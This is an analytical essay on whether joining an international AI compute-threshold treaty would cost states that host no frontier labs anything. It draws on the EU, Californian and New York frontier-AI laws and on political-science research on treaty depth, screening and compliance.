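# Would joining an AI treaty cost anything to states without frontier labs?

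## The question and the terms it uses

Researchers, campaign groups and some officials have proposed international agreements under which states would accept common rules for the companies that build the largest AI models. The proposals often tie those rules to the amount of computing used to build a model, partly because outsiders can measure computing more easily than what a model can do. Few countries host a company that works at this scale. It is unclear whether joining would change anything for the other countries and, if not, what their joining would mean.

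Suppose an international AI agency reports 190 member states, out of the 193 that belong to the United Nations. Its main rule applies only to training runs of more than 10^26 computing operations, and every such run in the world takes place under one of three governments. An outsider could learn hardly anything from the membership count alone about whether the agency restrains anyone. The rule would cover every such run if those three governments had joined, but none if they were the three that stayed out. Even if they had joined, the outsider would still have to find out whether they had changed any plans, or had joined because their companies already met the rule.

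### Terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.7. The European Union's AI Act has a fuller definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that includes "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second (a round figure for a modern AI processor) would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. Developers don't train on this scale by accident, and Pinsent Masons explains that the Act's recitals use similar reasoning. Such training takes so much planning that a developer should know in advance that it will exceed the threshold.

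A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies. The imaginary agency's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Proposals differ widely on what the rule requires above that point. A licensing duty requires a state to make its developers get official permission before they train or release certain models. For example, a government might forbid the release of any model above the threshold until a regulator has tested it. A development limit is a cap or ban on training or research that no permit can lift, such as a ban on anyone doing a training run above 10^27 FLOP.

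An accession condition is a duty or standard that a state must accept or meet to join. Suppose the agency admits a state only after its parliament has made it a crime to secretly conduct a training run above the threshold. All 190 members would have had to pass that law, including those where no company could afford such a run. This burden is small, but the threshold does not exempt those states from it.

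A frontier state has jurisdiction over a developer that trains models at or near the largest scale in the world, as the United States does over OpenAI and Anthropic. A state is bound by a rule if it or its companies would have to change what they do or plan to do because of that rule, and unbound otherwise. For example, if a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP, a state where a company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is bound, while a state where the largest run any company plans is 10^23 FLOP is unbound.

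"Frontier" and "bound" describe different things. A country with no laboratory of its own may sell chips or host data centres, and a rule on either could bind it. A frontier state may also be unbound by a rule that its companies already follow. California's law on frontier AI is close to an example of this second case. The legislature recorded in its findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The legal duty to publish changed little for a company that already published a good framework.

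The last two terms describe two reasons why a treaty's members may comply with it. The constraining effect is the change in a state's behaviour that the treaty causes, for example when a government cancels a planned training run because it has ratified. The screening effect is the tendency for the states that join to be those that would have behaved as required anyway, as when a government ratifies readily because nobody in the country was planning a run. Both governments have spotless compliance records, so a table of members and violations doesn't show how they differ, which is in what each would have done without the treaty.

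### Thresholds already in law

Legislators have put compute thresholds into domestic law, where the duties fall on companies. The lowest threshold is in the European Commission's guidelines, which count a model as "general-purpose" if its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, it can generate language, images or video, and it performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The guidelines allow exceptions both above and below that threshold. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal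 500, 2026).

The better-known European figure is 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model above that figure is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission may also place a model in that class on other criteria, whatever its training compute. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission from the moment it meets the condition or learns that it will, and it may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider has further duties, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report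 serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer of such a model must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new one. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident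 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the legislature passed an amended one the following March, according to Pozza, Scott and White. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties closely follow California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, under the New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Large developers that operate in New York must also register with the state, according to National Law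 Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

None of these thresholds triggers a licensing duty or a development limit in the sense defined above. A developer that crosses California's 10^26 threshold must publish documents and report incidents, but it does not need permission to train and faces no ceiling. A treaty could use the same number as the threshold for a ban, which would cover the same companies with far more at stake for them. A proposed treaty's threshold therefore largely determines who is bound, but how tightly depends on the duty attached to it.

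The California legislature also stated that it aimed to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so on a plain reading a firm that adapts somebody else's enormous model with a little extra training is not covered. If negotiators used the same definition in a treaty, it would deliberately place no obligations on states whose companies mainly adapt foreign models. If most members then had little to do, that would not be a sign of either bad drafting or restraint.

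Thresholds can also become outdated. The European figure reflects the technology of 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which Article 51 empowers it to do, but the Commission had not committed to an update. In California, from January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the definitions so that they keep applying to developers at the frontier. For a treaty, the choice between a fixed threshold and a moving one could matter more than the number itself. As large training runs become cheaper, a fixed threshold may bind a state that was unbound when it signed. If the threshold rises with the frontier, a country that stays some way behind may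 never meet it. A moving threshold could also be lowered, since the California findings acknowledge that models from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

These laws, however, are a poor guide to which countries a treaty would bind. New York's law applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state, and the location of the company's headquarters does not determine whether it is covered, as National Law Review points out. A jurisdiction with a large market can regulate foreign developers this way. A treaty would more likely place the duty on whichever government has authority over the developer or the data centre, and the number of such governments has to be measured.

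### Two claims in one

The suspicion about the imaginary agency's 190 members is really two claims, which need separate tests:

(a) The terms cost most states nothing.

(b) Their joining therefore shows little about the regime's power to constrain.

Claim (a) is a factual claim about particular states and rules, and it could be false in several ways. Accession may require every member to pass legislation, accept inspections or pay fees. A rule on chips may bind a supplier that trains no models. A state may also give something up by accepting a limit that does not affect it now but may later. That loss is called option cost here, and its size depends on how likely the state is to reach the threshold and how easily it could leave the treaty.

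Claim (b) is inferred from (a), and the inference deserves some suspicion. If joining is costly after all, a state that joins shows that it thinks membership is worth the cost, but this may still be no evidence of restraint on AI development. For example, all 190 members of the agency could pay heavy dues and accept intrusive inspections while the three governments with large training runs stay outside and continue those runs as before. So (b) could be at least partly true even if (a) is false. Claim (b) is also only about the number of members, not everything one might learn from the list of who they are. If the three frontier states are on the list, and the rule forbids something they had been about to do, one can learn a good deal from their membership, whatever one thinks of the other 187.

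Wide membership can also be useful even if (b) is true. Members without laboratories could share incident reports, help trace chips, or give the agency legitimacy it would lack with only three members. They could also make relocation harder, since a developer that meets a ceiling at home may look for a country without one and will find few if 190 states have accepted it. Even with these benefits, the number 190 can remain weak evidence that anyone has held back. Relocation does complicate (a), though, because the ceiling constrains a government that would have welcomed the developer, even if that government has no AI industry today and nobody thought it was giving anything up. The membership count doesn't distinguish such a government from one that no developer would ever have approached.

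As of December 2026, no treaty with a compute threshold, a licensing duty or a development limit for AI is in force, so nobody can compare what members did before and after joining one, and the evidence has to be indirect. Formal theory, which bears mainly on (b), can show what an observer may infer from a state's decision to join under certain assumptions about costs and motives, but not whether those assumptions hold. Statistical studies of treaties in other fields, such as human rights and the environment, examine real decisions and try to separate constraining from screening, but how far their results apply to AI is a matter of judgement. For (a), the most direct evidence comes from measuring where the computing power and the large models are, though this does not reveal what a government hopes to build. Draft treaty texts show the duties that their drafters would place on states without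 laboratories, before negotiators have bargained any of them away. The situation of particular countries, and the history of earlier treaties in which most members gave up little, can reveal costs that a threshold hides, but this evidence rests on a few cases, each with its own circumstances. The record of what governments have signed and voted for on AI is closest to the subject, but most of it consists of declarations and resolutions that required little of anyone, so the doubt about the 190 members applies to it as well.

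## Theory: what joining reveals when a rule does not bind

Political scientists had a similar argument in the 1990s, about compliance with treaties rather than membership. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and others had found that states mostly keep their treaty commitments, even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. These scholars blamed the lapses on ambiguous texts, governments' lack of capacity to comply, and social or economic changes outside anyone's control. They therefore recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial aid, and more openness about what each state was doing, rather than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, called them the managerial school, and accepted that compliance was generally good but disputed the inference that enforcement matters little.

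### High compliance with shallow treaties

They illustrated the problem with a school board member who doubts that cuts to music teaching do any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing, and counts the mistakes. She hears few in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she never checked how hard the pieces were, and an orchestra that is short of rehearsals can switch to easier music.

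States choose which treaties to join, and treaties differ in what Downs and colleagues call depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a treaty requires no departure, its members will comply perfectly without any enforcement. Their compliance therefore doesn't show how they would behave under a treaty that required more.

Downs and colleagues used a model of two trading states to show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Each state charges a 100% tariff, and both would gain from a mutual cut. But each would gain more, for one round, by keeping its tariff up while the other cuts. The only deterrent is that the other state would then abandon the treaty for some number of rounds. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. With the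 values they chose, a 5% cut needs a punishment of only two rounds, and even a permanent punishment can't sustain a cut larger than 37.19%. Other values would change these numbers, but a deeper treaty would still need a heavier punishment.

The history of arms control gave Downs and colleagues some support. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at the number each side already had or was building. SALT II reduced launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Both sides could comply with such terms without giving up much. Later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms fit the argument less well, because they required large cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues were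 inclined to count these treaties as deep, but doubted how deep they were, because the Soviet government whose plans would supply the comparison had ceased to exist. Their doubt is reasonable, but it also points to a weakness in the concept of depth, since nobody ever observes what states would have done without a treaty. They also conceded that their argument fails if states are seldom strongly tempted to cheat.

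For a cap on training runs, depth takes a simple form. Let b be the largest run that a state would otherwise host and L the limit, both in FLOP. The treaty's depth for that state is

d = max(0, b − L),

which is the part of the run that exceeds the limit, or zero if the run is below it. With L at 10^26, a planned run of 3 × 10^26 gives d = 2 × 10^26, while any unbound state has d = 0. The same text is therefore deep for one member and has no depth at all for another. An average across the whole membership would mostly reflect how many members have no large laboratory.

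Anyone can read L in the treaty, but b is a plan, and often a confidential one, so an outsider can read the whole treaty and still not know d. Exemptions and weak inspections make d even harder to determine. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade regime, distinguishes depth de jure, which members agree to on paper, from depth de facto, which researchers estimate from members' behavior. A cap of 10^26 FLOP might be very deep de jure but have no depth de facto, for instance if a national security exemption covered every run a government cared about.

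### What a member pays

A cap is only one of the things that membership can cost. In full, a member's cost is

C = F + nc + K + O.

F is the fixed cost of membership: annual dues, the parliamentary time needed to pass legislation, and the staff who write reports. Every member bears it, whatever its industry. The licensing cost, nc, is the number of runs above the licensing threshold, n, multiplied by the cost of permission for each, c, including fees, tests and delay. K is the value of the training that a state or its companies forgo because of the cap, and it is zero whenever d is zero. O is the option cost of a limit that may bind the state later.

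Joining costs a state nothing only if nc, K and O are all zero and F is trivial. These are separate conditions. Suppose a treaty requires licences from 10^25 FLOP and caps runs at 10^27. The cap does not affect a state with a planned run of 10^26, so d is zero, but the treaty still binds that state because it has to set up a licensing office and make its developer wait for a decision.

The option cost is the hardest of the four to dismiss. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance that within ten years a company will want to train above the cap on its territory. It values that business at $10 billion and thinks there is an even chance that it could not leave the treaty in time. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $250 million, which could easily exceed its dues. For a government that puts the chance of such a company at one in 100,000, the expected loss is only $50,000. Both governments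 have d = 0 today, and only evidence about particular countries can show which government most states resemble.

Governments will compare these costs with the benefits of membership. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that multilateral treaties waste incentives because they give every state the same agreement regardless of its compliance costs. If an AI treaty offered members access to advanced chips to persuade the few states with large training runs to accept a cap, every other state could join and claim the chips too. Those other states' accession would show that they wanted chips, but not that the cap was restricting anyone.

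### An example in odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. An observer multiplies their prior odds by this ratio to get their updated odds. If the ratio is 1, the observation was equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds do not change.

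Suppose an AI treaty is either strict, with a cap that will stop training runs some members want, or empty, with exemptions and weak inspections that will let those members carry on. An observer initially considers the two equally likely. Of the world's 193 states, three are bound, meaning that a strict cap would stop runs they want, and the other 190 are unbound. This time all of them join. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, not estimates, and assume for now that each state decides independently.

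| What the observer sees | Probability for each state if strict | Probability for each state if empty | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 unbound states join | 0.95 | 0.95 | None |
| Three bound states join | 0.3 | 0.9 | 27 to 1 towards "empty" |
| Each bound state then curtails a planned run | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4,096 to 1 towards "strict" |

The 190 accessions leave the odds that the treaty is strict unchanged, because each multiplies them by 1. Each bound state's accession multiplies them by one third, because a government with a lot to lose under a strict treaty joins more readily when it expects to lose nothing. After three such accessions, the observer should think the treaty 27 times as likely to be empty as strict. These signatures count against the treaty only until the bound states act. If each of the three then curtails a run that it had planned, the odds rise to 4,096/27,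 or about 152 to 1, in favor of "strict".

This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.05, which assumes that states rarely cancel large runs for their own reasons. Suppose instead that shortages of money or chips would have stopped 30% of such runs anyway. The three cancellations would then favour "strict" by only about 19 to 1, and the final odds would still favour "empty" by about 1.4 to 1. The cancellations outweigh the signatures only if each is more than three times as likely under a strict treaty as under an empty one. An observer therefore needs good evidence that the run was going to happen, and that dropping the plan was not what led the government to join. Separating these cases is hard even with decades of treaty data, as the dispute between the political scientists Jana von Stein and Beth Simmons illustrates.

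The three bound states might also decide together, each joining only if the others do. The observer should then count one joint decision to sign and one joint decision to hold back. The odds for "strict" after both decisions would be 16/3, or a little over 5 to 1, instead of 152 to 1.

### When small preferences seem to matter

The 190 accessions carried no information because the example gave unbound states the same probability of joining either kind of treaty. In practice, those states may well prefer one kind to the other. If large training runs are dangerous to everyone, a state that conducts none would gain from restraint elsewhere and give up nothing itself. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, builds such a preference into a model of treaty bargaining, in which every state would like all the others to stop the harmful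 activity.

Suppose an unbound state joins a strict treaty with probability 0.95 and an empty one with probability 0.90. Each accession then multiplies the odds that the treaty is strict by about 1.056. One accession is weak evidence, but 190 independent accessions would multiply the odds by nearly 29,000. If this calculation were sound, claim (b) would be wrong, and near-universal membership would almost prove that a treaty is strict.

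However, this result depends on a difference of five percentage points that nobody could measure and that might go in either direction. A strict treaty may also require more reports and inspections from everyone, which would raise F and make unbound states slightly less willing to join it. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same 190 accessions would favour "empty" by 29,000 to 1. Unbound states would also benefit from other countries' restraint whether or not they joined, so preferring a strict treaty gives them only a weak reason to join one. That reason would be stronger if the treaty's entry-into-force formula counted their ratifications towards the number needed to bring it into effect.

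A more basic fault is the assumption that states decide independently. Governments often join treaties in blocs. European Union members coordinate their positions, small states may follow a regional leader or a donor, and many parliaments ratify once enough others have done so. A state that joins because its neighbour did has not judged the treaty for itself, so counting both accessions counts the same evidence twice. If the 190 states decided as six blocs, the factor of 29,000 would shrink to about 1.4, and if they decided as twenty, to about 3.

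The independent version also makes it very unlikely that every state would join either treaty. If 190 states each joined the strict treaty with probability 0.95, independently of one another, the chance that all of them would join is about 1 in 17,000. For the empty treaty, with probability 0.90, it is about 1 in 490 million. The figure of 29,000 is the ratio between these two chances. An observer who saw all 190 join should suspect that they had not decided separately. With six blocs, the chance that all would join is 74% for the strict treaty and 53% for the empty one, so unanimity would be unremarkable in either case.

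### Large coalitions and small gains

Economists have reached a related conclusion about environmental treaties. No world government can enforce these treaties, so they have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two models that such an agreement can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1999) later showed, in a different model, that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among 200 or so countries only when the gains from it are "small".

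*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies this theory to disease control, describes how such a coalition holds together. Members cut pollution more as their number grows, so they reward a country for joining by cutting more and punish it for leaving by cutting less, though the punishment also hurts the remaining members.

A simplified game with invented numbers shows why a treaty that requires real cuts may attract few members. Each of 193 identical countries can cut its pollution at a cost of $1 billion, and each cut is worth $400 million to every country, including the one making it. No country will cut alone, since it would spend $1 billion to gain $400 million. If three countries cut together, each gains $1.2 billion, which exceeds its cost. The treaty collapses if one of them leaves, because two cuts are worth only $800 million to each remaining member. A fourth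 country would stay out, since it already gets $1.2 billion without cutting and would net only $600 million by joining. The treaty therefore stops at three members, each with a net gain of $200 million, although each country would net about $76 billion if all 193 made the cut.

A treaty can be almost universal because its members have so little to gain. If each cut is worth only $5.28 million to each country, a group needs 190 members before its cuts repay their cost. A treaty with 190 members is then stable, because if any one left, the remaining members' cuts would no longer repay their cost. But each member spends $1 billion to gain $1.0032 billion, a profit of $3.2 million. Even if all 193 countries joined, each would profit by only about $19 million.

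The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer looks like a counterexample because it combined wide participation with severe limits. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, which applies Barrett's theory to actual treaties, calls it perhaps the greatest challenge to that theory. FAO's answer draws on a 1988 analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which estimated that meeting the Protocol's obligations would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country did the same. On those numbers, the United States had reason to make the cuts even without a treaty, and FAO infers that the Protocol may have added little to what countries would have done anyway. The evidence for that global conclusion is thin, since it is largely one government's forecast for one country. The Protocol also restricted trade in the banned substances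 with states outside it, which gave even states with little interest in ozone a reason to join.

FAO's smaller cases fit the theory better. The International Plant Protection Convention had 81 signatories and required little more of them than a national plant protection body that could issue certificates and regulate plant imports. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 had four parties. It banned hunting seals at sea, compensated Canada and Japan with a share of the Russian and American harvest, and let each party's officials board and search the others' ships. If one party broke the rules and the others could not agree on a remedy, any of them could end the treaty.

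Barrett's result doesn't carry over directly to a cap on AI training. In his theory, a large coalition achieves little because every member is tempted to let the others do the work. Under a cap, 190 states have no large training runs to give up, so they hardly face this temptation. They could all join whether the treaty achieved a great deal or nothing. The theory does apply to the states that the cap binds, each of which would prefer that the others held back. FAO thinks cooperation should be capable of large gains on problems that involve only a few countries, but Barrett found that for some problems even three countries are "too many". By this reasoning, the prospects of the imaginary agency depend on what three governments can agree on.

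Gilligan likewise defines the parties in his model as the states relevant to the issue. A treaty to clean up the Black Sea has no reason to include the whole world, and many countries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals was negligible. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that it would help to limit climate talks to the twenty or so largest emitters, instead of including every UN member, even those with tiny emissions. This advice suits AI less well if developers can relocate, since they might move to a state that had no part in the talks.

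### Raising membership and depth in sequence

These results describe a treaty at one point in time, but its terms can change. A government that favours a weak agreement with many members can reply that it means to strengthen the terms later. A treaty can also begin with a few committed states and admit others once they are ready. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, favour this second approach, and expect treaties that start small to become deeper than those that start with many members. Gilligan illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that vote on one common level of pollution. If all eleven belong, the median state, which is the sixth-cleanest, gets its preferred level. If only the five cleanest belong, the median is the third-cleanest, and the standard is much stricter.

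Gilligan objects that this conflict between breadth and depth comes from requiring one level for everybody. Most treaties don't, and the conflict disappears when he lets each state have its own limit. In one of his examples, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among all five cuts the total from 6 to about 2.2. If the four leave out the fifth, the total is about 3.5, and the four also emit more themselves, because the fifth no longer offers them anything in return for deep cuts. Gilligan acknowledges that his result depends heavily on the treaty failing unless every invited state accepts it, so that no state can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. The fifth state would prefer to stay out, and so might a government with the world's largest training runs.

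An AI treaty with a single cap for all members is closer to the voting model than to Gilligan's. The many states without laboratories would be voting on a limit that does not restrict them now, and if they fear large training runs, they would vote for a low one. Broad membership would then make the written cap stricter. The three states bound by the cap could respond by not ratifying, since no vote can bind a country that stays outside. If they did, the treaty would have 190 members and a severe cap but would not affect any training run.

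Some evidence supports starting broad and tightening later. The parties to the Montreal Protocol revised it in 1990 to phase out 20 substances almost completely by the end of the century. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members, then added members and deepened its terms. Downs and colleagues point out that its enforcement also grew stronger. Under the old rules, a state that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling, whereas the World Trade Organization, which succeeded the GATT, adopts rulings unless every member objects. More recently, Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states settle for shallower terms in their initial trade agreements, but expect this not to happen in follow-up agreements.

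If negotiators plan to tighten an AI treaty in this way, a state that joins under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and agrees that a majority may later lower it, takes on an option cost that depends on how low the cap may go as well as on its current level. If the state cannot easily leave, its accession is slightly better evidence of commitment than d = 0 would imply. It would be better evidence still if a member stayed and complied after members lowered the cap to a level it was about to exceed, or after its own industry grew to reach the existing cap.

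## Statistical studies: who joins treaties and what joining changes

One rule in the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has given political scientists an unusually good chance to tell screening from constraining. The rule concerns foreign payments, and each IMF member chooses whether and when to accept it. Researchers can therefore compare governments that have accepted the rule with governments that have not. Nearly all of these governments are sometimes tempted to do what it forbids.

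### A promise about foreign payments

The IMF's Article VIII forbids governments to restrict payments for current international transactions, which include imports, interest, tourism and money sent to family abroad. An importer, for example, must be allowed to obtain the foreign currency it needs to pay a supplier. The rule does not cover capital movements. Governments that run short of foreign currency often want to ration it, and a new IMF member may keep its existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement with no deadline. Accepting Article VIII is voluntary but permanent. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that a country had about a 25% chance of accepting it within five years of joining the IMF, and a 50% chance within 31 years.

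Countries that accepted did not always comply. By 1997, 38 of them had perfect records, but the Dominican Republic had restricted payments in all 31 years of the data and El Salvador in 27, though both were committed throughout. The IMF seldom punished violators. Simmons argued that traders and investors enforced the commitment, because a government that breaks a public legal promise loses credibility with them.

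To test this, she used 3,100 yearly observations of 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Her statistical model estimated the probability that a country would restrict payments in a given year, allowing for its growth, reserves, balance of payments, use of IMF credit, exposure to swings in trade prices and time since it last had restrictions. A country that had not accepted Article VIII had an 87% probability of restricting payments, compared with 69% for an otherwise identical country that had accepted it. This gap of 18 percentage points varied with the time since a country had last imposed restrictions. It peaked at about 27 points after two years and had almost vanished by the sixth year, because by then few countries of either kind reimposed restrictions.

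Simmons also found that governments followed their neighbours. When the share of a region's countries that had accepted Article VIII was ten percentage points higher, the others accepted it at a 31% higher rate. This held after she allowed for the general rise in acceptances over the years. She attributed it to competition for international business. Whatever the reason, these governments did not decide independently, and those joining an AI treaty probably would not either.

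### The years before signature

The raw difference between the two groups is much larger than 18 points. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalysed the same data and found that countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for the others. But the IMF first pressed members to remove their restrictions and generally urged them to sign only once they had done so. Some of the difference therefore reflects which countries were urged to sign, rather than the effect of signing.

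The timing fits this account. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% before signature, beginning about four years ahead. After controlling for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish their behaviour in those four years from that of countries that had already signed.

Simmons's model had allowed for economic conditions too. The remaining worry was about influences that nobody had measured, such as how strongly a government believed in liberal economic policy. A government of firm believers would be more likely to sign and also less likely to restrict payments, and an ordinary comparison would give the treaty credit for the belief. To correct for this, von Stein estimated three equations together, which in simplified form are

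z = wγ + μ (how inclined a state is to sign),

y₁ = x₁β₁ + ε₁ (how inclined a signatory is to restrict payments),

y₀ = x₀β₀ + ε₀ (how inclined a non-signatory is to restrict payments).

Here w, x₁ and x₀ are the measured influences, γ, β₁ and β₀ are their weights, and μ, ε₁ and ε₀ stand for everything unmeasured. If μ and ε₁ are negatively correlated, the unmeasured factors that lead states to sign also make them less likely to restrict, and the ordinary comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect. The estimated correlation was −0.53 for signatories, which was statistically significant, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which was not.

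She then calculated the average non-signatory's probability of restricting payments, first with the non-signatories' equation and then with the signatories'. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, the commitment reduced the probability of their return by 13 percentage points. By the second year it had almost no effect, whereas the standard model estimated a reduction of 23 points. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the standard model found, depending on the year.

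Von Stein argued that investors can still learn something about a government from its signing of Article VIII, even if signing does not change what the government does next. A government has to spend effort and political capital before the IMF will encourage it to sign, and one that means to restrict payments again is unlikely to bother. Signing is informative only because the entry test is hard to pass. If an AI treaty admitted only states with no training run above 10^26 FLOP under way, a state without a large laboratory would qualify immediately, and its joining would reveal nothing about its intentions.

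### The reply

In the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a real problem but denied that screening was evidence that treaties do not constrain their members. If breaking a treaty harms a government, those that expect to break it will stay out, so a treaty that constrains its members should also screen them. A government may sign in good faith and be tempted to break the treaty years later by a crisis it had not foreseen. Because its reputation is at stake, it may then try harder than an uncommitted government to avoid imposing restrictions.

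The two sides also interpret the years before signature differently. Governments that intend to sign may drop their restrictions early to be sure they can comply, and Simmons and Hopkins would count this as an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had doubted this explanation because behaviour was best in the year of signature and then worsened, which would damage any reputation a government had been building. Eventual signatories had also restricted less than countries that never signed, even more than four years before signing. The same disagreement could arise over a government that cancels a large training run during talks on an AI treaty and signs the following year. A study that measured changes only from signature onward would miss the cancellation.

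Their statistical objections were more damaging. The selection model relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured influences are distributed. It also included a variable marking the years after signature, which perfectly predicts that a country has signed. A model of this type cannot produce reliable estimates with such a variable. In 1,232 cases, the model estimated the probability of having signed at above 99.9999%.

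Simmons and Hopkins then reran von Stein's model without the correction for selection. One year after a country's last restriction, the estimated effect was 16.4 points without the correction and 12.9 with it. After two years, the estimates were 2.3 and 1.2 points. The effect nearly disappears in the second year either way, so selection cannot be the main reason. Most of the gap between the two sides came from other choices, above all how each model handled the time since the last restriction. This weakens von Stein's conclusion, but it is also a problem for Simmons, whose peak of 27 points in the second year evidently depended on one of several reasonable ways of modelling time.

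For a new estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. They divided the data into six-year windows and found 66 countries that signed in the fifth year of a window, and 1,634 other windows in which a country did not sign. For each window they calculated a propensity score, the estimated probability that the country would sign given everything measured about it. The average was 0.43 for the signatories and 0.02 for the rest, so most of the non-signatories were too unlikely to sign to serve as a comparison. They found partners for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. Each pair had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar propensity scores. As a group, the signatories also resembled their partners in openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade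 regime, which the study used as signs of a government's will to liberalise.

Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 points in the year of signature and by 24.2 points in the year after. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of effects compatible with the data, were −0.7 to 35.6 points and 3.9 to 43.1 points. The second interval excludes zero, but it includes both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's 27. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody measured, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledged.

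The matched countries had much more left to change than signatories in general, and this difference matters for AI. In one of the matched datasets, 66% of the future signatories still restricted payments in the year before they signed, while in von Stein's fuller group the share had fallen to 31%. This may partly explain why the estimated effect was so large. Based on the exchange as a whole, Article VIII probably restrained some governments in the first year or so after they lifted restrictions, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

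### Nuclear weapons and hidden motives

Yonatan Lupu's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013) offers another way to infer motives that can't be measured directly. It treats each treaty as a vote and estimates a state's preferences from the other treaties it has or hasn't joined, much as researchers place legislators on a scale using their voting records. States that tend to join the same treaties end up close together on the scale. A researcher can then compare a member of the treaty under study with a nearby non-member. If two countries made the same choice on 48 of 50 earlier treaties and only one of them joined the fifty-first, a general distaste for treaties probably doesn't explain the difference.

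This method could be badly misleading for a cap on AI training because it measures a general willingness to join treaties. The motive that matters here is an interest in training very large models, and a country's record on older treaties is weak evidence of that. A country with the world's largest training runs and a country with no AI industry might have identical records on treaties about torture, whaling and customs forms. The method would treat them as comparable, although only the first has anything to lose under the cap.

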